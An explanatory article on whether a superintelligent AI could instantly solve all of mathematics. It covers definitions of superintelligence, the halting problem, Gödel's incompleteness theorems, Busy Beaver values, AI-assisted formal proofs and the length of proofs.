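# Could a General Intelligence Instantly Solve All of Mathematics? Superintelligence and the Limits of Computation

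## What would it mean for a general intelligence to solve all of mathematics?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people do. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Popular writing often conflates the two and adds the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would answer any question instantly. Mathematics is the natural place to test that idea. It needs no laboratory or data from the outside world, so thinking alone seems enough to answer its questions. Mathematicians have also proved theorems about which questions no method can answer and how much work some answers take, which nobody has done for history or medicine.

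Popular accounts of superintelligence vary in how much power they attribute to it. The author and technologist Ramez Naam described, and rejected, a scenario in which "in a blink of an AI, a 'godlike' intelligence bootstraps into being". *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the site gwern.net, quotes the passage and disputes Naam's reason for rejecting the scenario, that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Adams (2026), in *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a post on an investor's blog, summarizes the fear, held by people he disagrees with, that hydrogen bombs are "mere playthings" next to an artificial superintelligence. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, connects these ideas to mathematics through the inference that if AI can solve problems that resisted generations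 of mathematicians, it would presumably go on to surpass people at everything. He is wary of this inference because he thinks standard measures of intelligence miss judgment and imagination.

None of these writers attributes to anyone the exact claim that an AGI would instantly solve all of mathematics. Naam's "blink" refers to how fast such a mind would come into being. The claim about mathematics comes from taking "godlike" literally, and it goes far beyond what the people who defined these terms meant.

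### What the definitions promise

The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes his guess that computers would reach a pulse rate of "say a million" times the brain's, and his view that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need to be "ultraparallel", with a great many operations running side by side, which suggests he did not expect unlimited speed.

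In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He also warned that the exponential growth of computing power must eventually end, because physics limits how much information matter can store and process. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined the term more loosely, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It also distinguished three forms, which *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes. A speed superintelligence does what a human intellect does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly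 qualitatively smarter".

Speed is the easiest of these to quantify. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's estimate that an emulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times faster, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (eight hours times a million is about 913 years). That is still a finite amount of work, and a problem that would take people ten million years would take this faster mind about ten thousand working days.

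Collective and quality superintelligence are harder to measure. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, points out that ten times as many people looking for one fact on the internet would find it only a bit sooner, whereas one person thinking ten times as fast would need a tenth of the time. More minds help when a task can be split into parts. The post summarises Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence as the ability to carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, by analogy with the gap between people and other animals. This form comes closest to the popular picture, but it is still defined by comparison with people.

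Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar. It defines an AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence must reliably beat hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A machine could therefore spend a year on one theorem and still qualify. Genewein and colleagues add that progress far beyond the human level would not make such a system omnipotent. No computer can run Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the ideal agent they place at the far end of their scale.

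### Algorithms, proofs and what a computer can check

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that someone can follow without any judgment. An old example is Euclid's method, which finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers by dividing the larger by the smaller, then repeatedly dividing the last divisor by the last remainder until the remainder is 0. The final divisor is the answer. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the greatest common divisor is 6.

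A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is the standard mathematical model of a device that follows an algorithm. It has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules. Suppose the tape holds a row of strokes, and the head moves right when it reads a stroke, but writes a stroke and stops when it reads a blank. This machine adds one. Given three strokes, it stops after four steps and leaves four strokes. Every known digital computer can compute only what some Turing machine can compute, and a person with enough paper and patience could compute the same things. A fast machine differs from a slow one in the time it takes, its memory and its method.

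*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates Good's definition for Turing machines, calling one superintelligent if its intelligence far surpasses that of every human in every intellectual domain. A machine that meets this definition is still a Turing machine, so it cannot do anything that is impossible for all Turing machines.

Proofs have an equally mechanical side. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms, which are the starting statements, and rules of inference, which allow new statements to follow from old ones. One such rule, modus ponens, leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A proof is a chain of such steps that begins at the axioms, and a theorem is a statement at which some proof arrives. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, use Peano arithmetic as their example, a system for the whole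 numbers which writes 1 as S0 ("the successor of zero") and 2 as SS0. Two of its axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). To prove that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), by the second axiom.
2. S0 + 0 = S0, by the first axiom.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, by substituting line 2 into line 1.

Most working mathematics rests, at least in principle, on a stronger system, the set theory known as ZFC.

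Anyone can check those three lines without understanding what a number is. Finding them is harder, because the rules permit many moves at each line and most of them don't help. If just two moves were available at every line, a fifty-line proof would be one of 2⁵⁰ possible paths, or about a thousand trillion, while checking it would mean reading fifty lines. Factoring is also harder to do than to check. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying primes in order takes 24 divisions, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Mathematicians and good programs do not search blindly. Complexity theory, the study of how many steps problems require, addresses how much of the search a clever method can always avoid.

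Lean is a programming language that automates the checking. A person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a small core program verifies that each step obeys the rules. Barkeshli and colleagues report that AI agents have contributed hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean code to formal proofs of known theorems, far more than any referee would read carefully. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms in use, unless the core program has a bug or the author has slipped in an extra axiom.

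Lean does not check that the formal statement is the one its author meant. For example, natural numbers cannot be negative, so Lean's standard definition of subtraction on them makes 2 − 3 equal to 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, which is false under ordinary subtraction. In a larger project, a condition that nothing satisfies or a definition that is slightly too broad can similarly leave the intended problem unsolved even though the proof is valid. Someone who knows the field has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, even if nobody reads the proof. So a claimed proof, a machine-checked proof and a proof that mathematicians have reviewed are three separate things. Lean also cannot check whether the result is new or worth having.

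### How work grows, and what "instantly" could mean

Complexity theorists measure work against input size, usually written n, such as the number of digits in a number or cities on a map. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² single-digit multiplications. This is polynomial growth, in which n is raised to a fixed power. Trying every setting of n on–off switches takes 2ⁿ trials, which is exponential growth, since each extra switch doubles the work.

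| Steps required | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second | about a microsecond | about 13 days | about 40 trillion years |

Bostrom's millionfold speed-up would cut the 13 days to about a second, but the 40 trillion years would still be 40 million. In the same time, a machine a million times faster can handle inputs a hundred times larger if the method needs n³ steps, but only about twenty more switches if it needs 2ⁿ.

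Figures like these usually describe the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of a given size, and the inputs that arise in practice can be far easier. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that people have nonetheless solved instances with as many as 85,900 cities. So the bottom rows of the table apply to methods that have to work on every input, and they do not predict how long any particular problem will take.

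"Instantly" can mean at least three things. Literally, it means in no time at all. No algorithm can achieve that, because it has to take at least one step, and a physical machine needs some time and energy for each step. The physics of computing determines the minimum. "Instantly" can also mean too quickly for people to notice. Whether a machine could prove a theorem that quickly depends on how long the shortest proof is and how much computation it takes to find, so the answer may well differ from one theorem to the next. The most modest sense is "faster than any human", which is roughly what Good and Bostrom had in mind. The relevant evidence is the record of AI systems on open problems, which does not show instant answers. Klainerman's essay mentions a mathematical feat that reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

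### Three claims in one

"Solving all of mathematics" can also mean different things. One is settling every problem now open. That list is finite, since finitely many people have written down finitely many questions. For any finite list of yes-or-no questions, some program prints the right answers in order, because a program can simply contain the answers. The difficulty is knowing which program it is. Results about questions that no algorithm can answer concern infinite classes of questions, so they do not rule this version out. However, some open problems may be independent of ZFC, meaning that they can be neither proved nor refuted from its axioms, and others may have proofs that are too long to write down or take too much computation to find. The list also keeps changing, since a good solution tends to raise new questions, and Klainerman sees the creative core of mathematics as discovering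 concepts more than proving theorems.

Solving all of mathematics could instead mean producing every theorem. Barkeshli and colleagues picture the provable statements of a formal system as a vast network that grows from the axioms. In what they call the silliest example of this growth, one starts with k statements and, in each round, joins every pair from the previous round with "and". Small factors aside, the count goes from k to k², k⁴ and k⁸, reaching k raised to the power 2ʲ after j rounds, which is doubly exponential growth. Ten statements become about 10¹²⁸ after seven rounds, compared with an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The rounds never end, so no machine will ever have produced every theorem. A simple program will eventually produce any given theorem if it applies every rule in every possible way, round after round, and never runs out of time or memory. Intelligence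 helps to find the interesting theorems early. Barkeshli and colleagues expect the network's rapid growth to leave people unexplored directions however capable AI becomes.

The most ambitious version is a machine that answers any mathematical question. The obstacle is undecidability, which means that for some classes of yes-or-no questions, no single algorithm gives the right answer every time. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses this to pose a dilemma for anyone who defines AGI as the ability to solve any problem. If the class of problems is broad enough, it includes the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can solve every case of that, however much data it was trained on. If we narrow the class until an algorithm can succeed, the success comes from the narrowing, and "universal" describes only competence in a bounded domain, like a pocket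 calculator's competence at eight-digit addition.

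## Does every mathematical question have an answer that a machine can find?

In 1928 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any precisely stated mathematical claim is true. This is called the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes the results that ended Hilbert's hope. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no formal system with mechanically listed axioms captures all the truths of mathematics and nothing else. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that even if we accept an incomplete system, no mechanical procedure can sort statements into those the system proves, those it refutes and those it leaves open. This section starts with Turing's argument because it is easier to follow and Gödel's theorem follows from it in a few lines.

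### Why no program can decide halting

Some programs stop and others run forever. Euclid's method always stops, because the remainders keep shrinking. A program that looks for an odd number divisible by 2 never stops. The halting problem asks for a single program, H, that takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether that program would stop on that input. Turing's own paper asked a slightly different question, about machines that go on printing digits forever, but textbooks now use the halting version:

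1. A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another's text as input. It can also take its own, just as a spelling checker can check the file that contains its code.
2. Suppose that H exists.
3. Use H to write a program D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to find out whether p stops when it runs on its own text. If H reports that p stops, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that p runs forever, D stops.
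4. Run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have reported that D runs forever, so H was wrong. If D runs forever, H must have reported that D stops, so H was wrong again.
5. Since H was supposed to be right every time, H cannot exist.

This argument holds however fast H runs, because step 3 can still build a D from it. Patching H to give the right answer about D produces a new program, and step 3 can build another D from that program.

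Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but there is no general method for confirming that a program will never stop. AIXI would need such a method, which is part of why no computer can run it. Hilbert's procedure would have supplied one, because "this program stops on this input" can be translated into a statement about whole numbers, with the contents of the machine's tape coded as a number.

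### From halting to incompleteness

A formal system F that can express statements about programs and proves only true ones must leave some halting question unsettled. If F settled them all, then for each program and input it would prove either "this stops" or "this never stops". We could then write a program that checks all possible proofs in order of length until it finds a proof of either statement. It would always find one, and the statement proved would be true, so this program would decide halting, which no program can do. Any question F leaves unsettled must be about a program that never stops, since F can prove that a program stops by writing out its run step by step.

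This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. It shows that an unprovable truth exists without giving an example. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, a page from an online research collaboration, gives one: a machine M that lists the theorems of a theory and stops if it finds the statement "M never stops". If M stopped, the theory would have proved something false. So M never stops, and the theory cannot prove that it never stops.

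Both arguments assume that the system proves nothing false. The modern theorem assumes less. It applies to every formal system that meets three conditions:

- The system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, which makes it complete but useless.
- An algorithm can list its axioms. Without this condition one could simply take every true statement about whole numbers as an axiom, but then nobody could check whether a given line of a proof was an axiom.
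- It contains enough arithmetic to write out and verify any finite computation. A small fragment of Peano arithmetic suffices. Weaker systems can escape: in 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and an algorithm decides every statement in it.

Gödel's original proof needed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra condition in 1936. A program similar to Turing's D also avoids it. Given the text of a program p, let Z search F's proofs for a proof or a disproof of the statement "p outputs 0 when run on its own text". If Z finds a proof, it outputs 1. If it finds a disproof, it outputs 0. Suppose Z is run on its own text. If it outputs 0, F has proved that it does not, but F can also prove that it does by writing out the run. If it outputs 1, F has proved that it outputs 0, but F can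 also prove that it does not by writing out the run. Either way F is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, Z runs forever, and F can neither prove nor disprove that Z outputs 0, although it is true that Z does not.

A system with a little more arithmetic can carry out that argument about itself, so it can prove "if F is consistent, Z never outputs 0". If it could also prove that F is consistent, it would prove that Z never outputs 0, which we just saw it cannot do. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

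### Equations and infinite sets

Programs that run on their own text look contrived. Diophantine equations are a good test of whether the problem also arises in ordinary mathematics. They are polynomial equations for which we want whole-number solutions. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, while x² + y² = 3 has none. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a method to determine, for any such equation, whether a solution exists.

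Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved in 1961 that no such method exists if the equations may also contain variable exponents, as in 2ˣ. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich showed how to replace the exponents with ordinary polynomials, using the Fibonacci numbers, which grow exponentially. Together these results show how to turn any program into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that decided all Diophantine equations would therefore decide whether any given program stops.

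The same recipe can produce an equation that standard mathematics cannot settle. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page maintained by researchers who study small Turing machines, reports that Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz built one in 2012. Their equation has a solution only if a theory closely related to ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the equation has no solution, but ZFC cannot prove this.

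The continuum hypothesis is different because mathematicians posed it long before anyone knew about incompleteness. Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers form a larger infinite set than the whole numbers, and in 1878 he conjectured that no set has a size in between. Gödel showed in the late 1930s that ZFC cannot refute the conjecture, by describing a restricted universe of sets in which all the axioms hold and the conjecture is true. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it either. He used a method called forcing to add new sets to a universe, making the conjecture false while keeping the axioms true. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent.

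Whether a program halts never depends on the continuum hypothesis. Adding the hypothesis or its negation to the ZFC axioms doesn't make any new statement about whole numbers provable, so no computation could count as evidence for or against it. Some philosophers conclude that the question has no definite answer. If they are right, there is no answer for a superintelligence to find. Otherwise, it would need a way of knowing about infinite sets that goes beyond the accepted axioms.

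### How small can an unanswerable question be?

The Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, lets mathematicians ask where the limits begin. It is defined using Turing machines that have only the symbols 0 and 1 and n states, where a state is a row in the machine's table of rules. When started on a tape of zeros, some of these machines run forever and others eventually stop. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops.

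No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any n-state machine stops on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. An upper bound on BB(n) would work just as well, so BB(n) must eventually exceed every function a program can compute.

| States | BB(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
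| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | unknown; more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 |
| 215 or more | ZFC cannot prove any value |

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the five-state case, giving the first new Busy Beaver value in over 40 years. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps in 1989. The hard part was proving that any five-state machine that runs longer never stops. There are about 17 trillion five-state tables, but many differ only in state names or unused rules, which left 181,385,789 machines to check. According to *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), running the machines and looking for simple loops settled about 97 per cent of them. The others required more elaborate methods, and a handful needed individual proofs. The collaboration completed its proof in 2024 in Coq (now called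 Rocq), a proof checker similar to Lean. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that a leading conference on the theory of computing accepted the paper, so the result has been peer-reviewed as well as machine-checked.

Six states are already much harder. In the notation of the table, 10↑↑3 means a tower of three tens, 10 to the power 10¹⁰, or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. In 2022, the record lower bound for BB(6) was a tower of about fifteen tens. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a contributor to the collaboration raised it in June 2025 and again nine days later. The new bound is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a third tower of about eight tens. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still lists this as the record in November 2026.

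Researchers had also narrowed the undecided six-state machines to 608 essentially different ones by the end of October 2026, with considerable help from AI. Antihydra, one of the machines still undecided, illustrates the difficulty. It effectively starts with 8 and repeatedly adds half the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, it will almost certainly never stop. But nobody knows how to prove that it won't, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a similar rule.

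No known result shows that ZFC cannot settle whether Antihydra halts. As of early November 2026, the smallest machine that ZFC was known to be unable to settle had 215 states. Such machines search through the proofs of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and stop if they find a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, such a machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. ZFC cannot prove it either, because adding the axiom of choice does not change what the theory can prove about halting.

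The first explicit example, by Adam Yedidia and Aaronson in 2016, had 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the figure had fallen to 432 by August 2025, and four new machines lowered it to 215 between 11 and 21 October 2026. ChatGPT helped with two of the designs, and Claude helped to write machine-checked proofs for the last three. The true threshold for exceeding ZFC is somewhere from 6 to 215 states, and Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

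BB(215) is still a definite whole number. With its value, one could in principle run the 215-state machine for that many steps, see that it had not stopped, and conclude that ZF is consistent. That is why ZF cannot prove what the number is.

### What a halting device would leave undone

Suppose someone had a device that answered every halting question correctly. No Turing machine could do this, so the device would exceed anything the definitions of superintelligence require. It would settle a good deal of mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and was still open in early December 2026, claims that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A simple program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping at the first counterexample. *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, a 2016 blog post by Aaronson, gives such a program as a Turing machine with 4,888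 states. The device would settle the conjecture by reporting whether that machine stops.

This works because Goldbach's conjecture has the form "for every x, a certain property holds", and a computer can check the property for any particular x in finite time. Other statements alternate "for every" with "there exists". The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) reported in September on a controversy over AI work connected with this conjecture. Equivalently, the conjecture says that for every number n there exists a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. For any one n, the device could determine whether such a p exists by determining whether a search for it stops. But we need the answer for every n. A program could use the device to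 check n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first n that has no such p. The device can't determine whether that program ever stops, because it only handles ordinary programs, and this one uses the device.

We could imagine a stronger device that decides halting for programs that consult the original one. Turing's argument then applies again. If a program that consults the original device could decide halting for all such programs, we could use it to build another D. However many devices we add in this way, programs that consult them cannot decide halting for all programs with the same access. The arithmetical hierarchy, which Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski developed in the 1940s, classifies statements about whole numbers by how many times "for every" and "there exists" alternate. Each additional alternation gives a class of questions that the devices for lower levels cannot decide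 in general. The continuum hypothesis is outside the hierarchy because it is about arbitrary sets of real numbers.

A statement high in the hierarchy is not necessarily hard. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved, without any device, that there is some number k such that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly k. That statement needs three alternating quantifiers (there exists a k such that for every n there exists a pair beyond n), one more than the twin prime conjecture. The original halting device might also settle the twin prime conjecture indirectly. We could ask it about the stronger claim that a twin pair always lies between n and 10n, which has the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. If the stronger claim is true, the twin prime conjecture follows, but if it is false, the conjecture remains open.

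### Can a machine just adopt stronger axioms?

A machine, like a person, can use axioms beyond those of ZFC. If ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, a machine can add "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom and deduce that the 215-state machine never stops. The new system still meets Gödel's conditions, so it has its own unprovable truths, and the machine can add another axiom, and so on. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that a suitable version of this process, continued beyond all the finite stages, proves every true statement about whole numbers. But to continue that far, the machine must choose among instructions for the later stages, and no algorithm can tell which instructions are sound.

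Set theorists also study large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist. One is that there are arbitrarily large "subtle" cardinals. Adding this axiom to ZFC gives a stronger theory that can prove ZFC is consistent, but BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine from February 2026 whose halting the stronger theory cannot settle. In 1967, Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that the familiar large cardinal axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis either.

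Justifying a new axiom is harder, because an axiom can be false without producing a contradiction. Suppose ZFC is consistent and we add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC cannot refute this axiom, so the combined system is also consistent. But it proves that the 215-state machine stops, which is false, so a machine that adopted the axiom would be wrong about that program without ever running into a contradiction.

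Mathematicians therefore defend new axioms in other ways. They may argue that an axiom follows from the idea of a set, or point to how well its consequences fit together. Anyone who already relies on ZFC can, it seems, easily accept that it is consistent, but large cardinals take more persuasion. Experts still disagree about the continuum hypothesis. The set theorist W. Hugh Woodin argued against it around 2001 and later pursued a programme that would make it true. A superintelligent machine might well be better than people at weighing such arguments, but its conclusions would still be judgments, and people would have to decide how far to trust them. Aaronson quotes a 1956 letter in which Gödel imagined machines taking over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, "apart from the postulation of axioms".

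### Which famous problems does this put out of reach?

Undecidability applies only to infinite classes of questions, so the theorems do not show that any particular open problem is unsolvable. A single statement can be independent of a particular formal system, but mathematicians have to prove this for each statement separately, as Gödel and Cohen did for the continuum hypothesis.

A statement like Goldbach's conjecture must be true if the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute it. The Irish Times' *Goldbach’s conjecture* explains that if the conjecture were false, some even number would not be the sum of two primes, and a finite search would find that number and refute the conjecture. The article adds that, apart from the conjecture's age, there is no solid reason to suspect that it is independent of the axioms.

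The age of an open problem is weak evidence that it cannot be proved, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. This conjecture of 1859 concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed. It too is equivalent to a statement of Goldbach's form, and Yedidia built a 5,372-state machine that stops only if the hypothesis is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had developed with the company's model Claude. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations from the Lean community certified the formal proof a day later, but nobody yet fully understands it. If the proof stands, a problem that was open for 167 years could be solved from existing axioms all along.

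Incompleteness can still matter in practice, because no general method can identify every statement that is independent of ZFC. If a machine fails to settle a statement after a long search, the statement may be independent, or the machine may need a better idea or a longer search.

### Do people escape the limit?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows human minds to be more than machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a mathematician can prove exactly what some formal system F can prove. By Gödel's theorem, there is a statement G that F cannot prove if F is consistent. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, which contradicts the supposition. Because this works for every F, Lucas concluded that no machine can match a human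 mind. Penrose then proposed that the brain exploits some physical process that no Turing machine can simulate.

The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam had already made in 1960, is that the argument leaves out a condition. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if F is consistent*, then G is true, and F can usually prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. We may feel confident of this for a short list of familiar axioms. But if F describes everything a human mathematician might come to believe, it would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell by looking that it was free of contradiction. Able people have been wrong about much simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms on which Gottlob Frege had spent years trying to base arithmetic.

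Penrose answered that he meant the beliefs that mathematicians consider beyond doubt after careful reflection, and that these are surely sound. But a machine could still produce exactly those beliefs. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that the argument allows for the possibility that we are machines and cannot find out which machine we are. In that case, we could not write down our own F, and so could not construct our own G.

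C. H. Whiteley gave a simpler illustration in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. This hardly suggests that other people have a power of reasoning he lacks. Similarly, one machine can accept a true sentence that another cannot prove. It is easy to write a program that takes any formal system and prints its G, and a program that assumes the system is consistent can then accept G, as a person would. Neither Lucas nor Penrose identified a theorem that people can prove but a machine given the same axioms could not.

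## How long can it take to find a proof that exists?

With unlimited time and memory, a simple program can find a proof of any theorem of a formal system. It can write out every string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one is a valid proof of the theorem.

Checking every possible string for a proof is slow because there are so many strings. The three-line proof that 1 + 1 = 2 in Peano arithmetic has 31 symbols, counting the two line breaks but not the spaces or the notes about axioms, and uses only seven different symbols. There are 7³¹ strings of that length made from those symbols, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about five billion years to check them all. Bostrom's millionfold speed-up would cut that to five thousand years.

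Checking every candidate is not feasible for longer proofs. Aaronson considers a proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of ordinary text. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, or roughly 10³⁰¹, and he remarks that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer can check them all. For a one-page proof of 3,000 characters, each chosen from 64 possibilities, the number of candidates has more than 5,400 digits.

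Mathematicians write proofs that run to hundreds of pages, so they are clearly using a better method than this. How much better a method could get depends on how long the shortest proof is and how hard it is to find. The shortest proof may be too long to write down in practice, and even a short one may take a great deal of work to find.

### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Exhaustive search also runs forever if the statement has no proof, and however long it has run, we can't tell whether it will eventually find one. We could fix this if we knew in advance how long a proof might need to be. Suppose that every theorem with n symbols has a proof with at most b(n) symbols, and that a program can compute b(n). Given a statement with n symbols, we could compute b(n) and check every string up to that length. If none of them were a proof, the statement would have no proof.

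Suppose a computable function b(n) bounded the length of the shortest proof of every theorem with n symbols. We could then decide which statements the system proves by checking every proof up to that length. Church and Turing showed that no program can decide this for a consistent system with enough arithmetic, so no computable b exists. Infinitely many theorems with n symbols therefore need proofs longer than even an exponential tower of n tens. If there were only finitely many exceptions, we could list them and raise the bound to cover them, which would give us a computable b.

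The record six-state Turing machine shows where such long proofs come from. Its table of rules fits on one line, but its run is too long for anyone to write out. Researchers showed that it stops by finding general rules that cover huge stretches of its run at once. Such shortcuts can't always exist, because they would give us the computable bound we just ruled out.

None of this means that the theorems people care about have enormous proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure, fills well over 10,000 journal pages, but it is exceptionally long. The length of a theorem's first proof is also a poor guide to the length of its shortest one. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to give a nearly complete proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Niels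 Henrik Abel published a six-page proof in 1824.

### Stronger axioms, shorter proofs

The length of a proof also depends on the axioms. Gödel published a theorem about this in 1936, now known as the speed-up theorem. Consider the statement "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If Peano arithmetic had such a proof, it could also prove that the short proof exists, by checking it line by line, and this would contradict the statement. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement has no short proof and is therefore true. Peano arithmetic can prove the statement by checking that no shorter string is a proof of it, but that takes at least a googolplex symbols.

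The reasoning in the last paragraph is itself a proof, a few lines long, that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent. If we add that assumption as an axiom, the shortest proof shrinks from a googolplex symbols to something a person could write out.

If a statement A is independent of a system F, adding A as an axiom also shortens some of F's proofs by more than any computable bound. For any statement B, the enlarged system has a short proof of "A or B", since it follows immediately from A. Suppose that whenever F alone can prove "A or B", its proof is longer by at most some computable amount. Then a program could search F's proofs up to that length and determine, for every B, whether F proves "A or B". But F proves "A or B" exactly when F plus "not A" proves B, so the program would also decide what F plus "not A" proves. No program can do that, because F plus "not A" is consistent and contains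 arithmetic.

So a machine that adopts stronger axioms gets shorter proofs of some theorems it could already prove, as well as new theorems.

The logician George Boolos gave an example without any self-reference in "A Curious Inference" (1987), which Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, tried out on automated theorem provers. It has five axioms. With the natural reading of Boolos's symbols, they are:

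- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
- The number 1 has a certain property, d.
- If x has property d, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property d. This is easy to see, because f(5, 5) is a whole number and every whole number has the property. But f grows extremely fast. The axioms make f(1, y) equal to 2y, f(2, y) equal to 2ʸ, and f(3, y) equal to a tower of y twos. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

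First-order logic can generalise about numbers but not about properties of numbers. A first-order proof that uses no lemmas (a "cut-free" proof) has to show that 2 has the property, then 3, then 4, and so on. Boolos showed that such a proof needs on the order of f(5, 5) steps. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) adds that allowing lemmas would not make the first-order proof short, because the lemma that makes a short proof possible has to generalise about properties.

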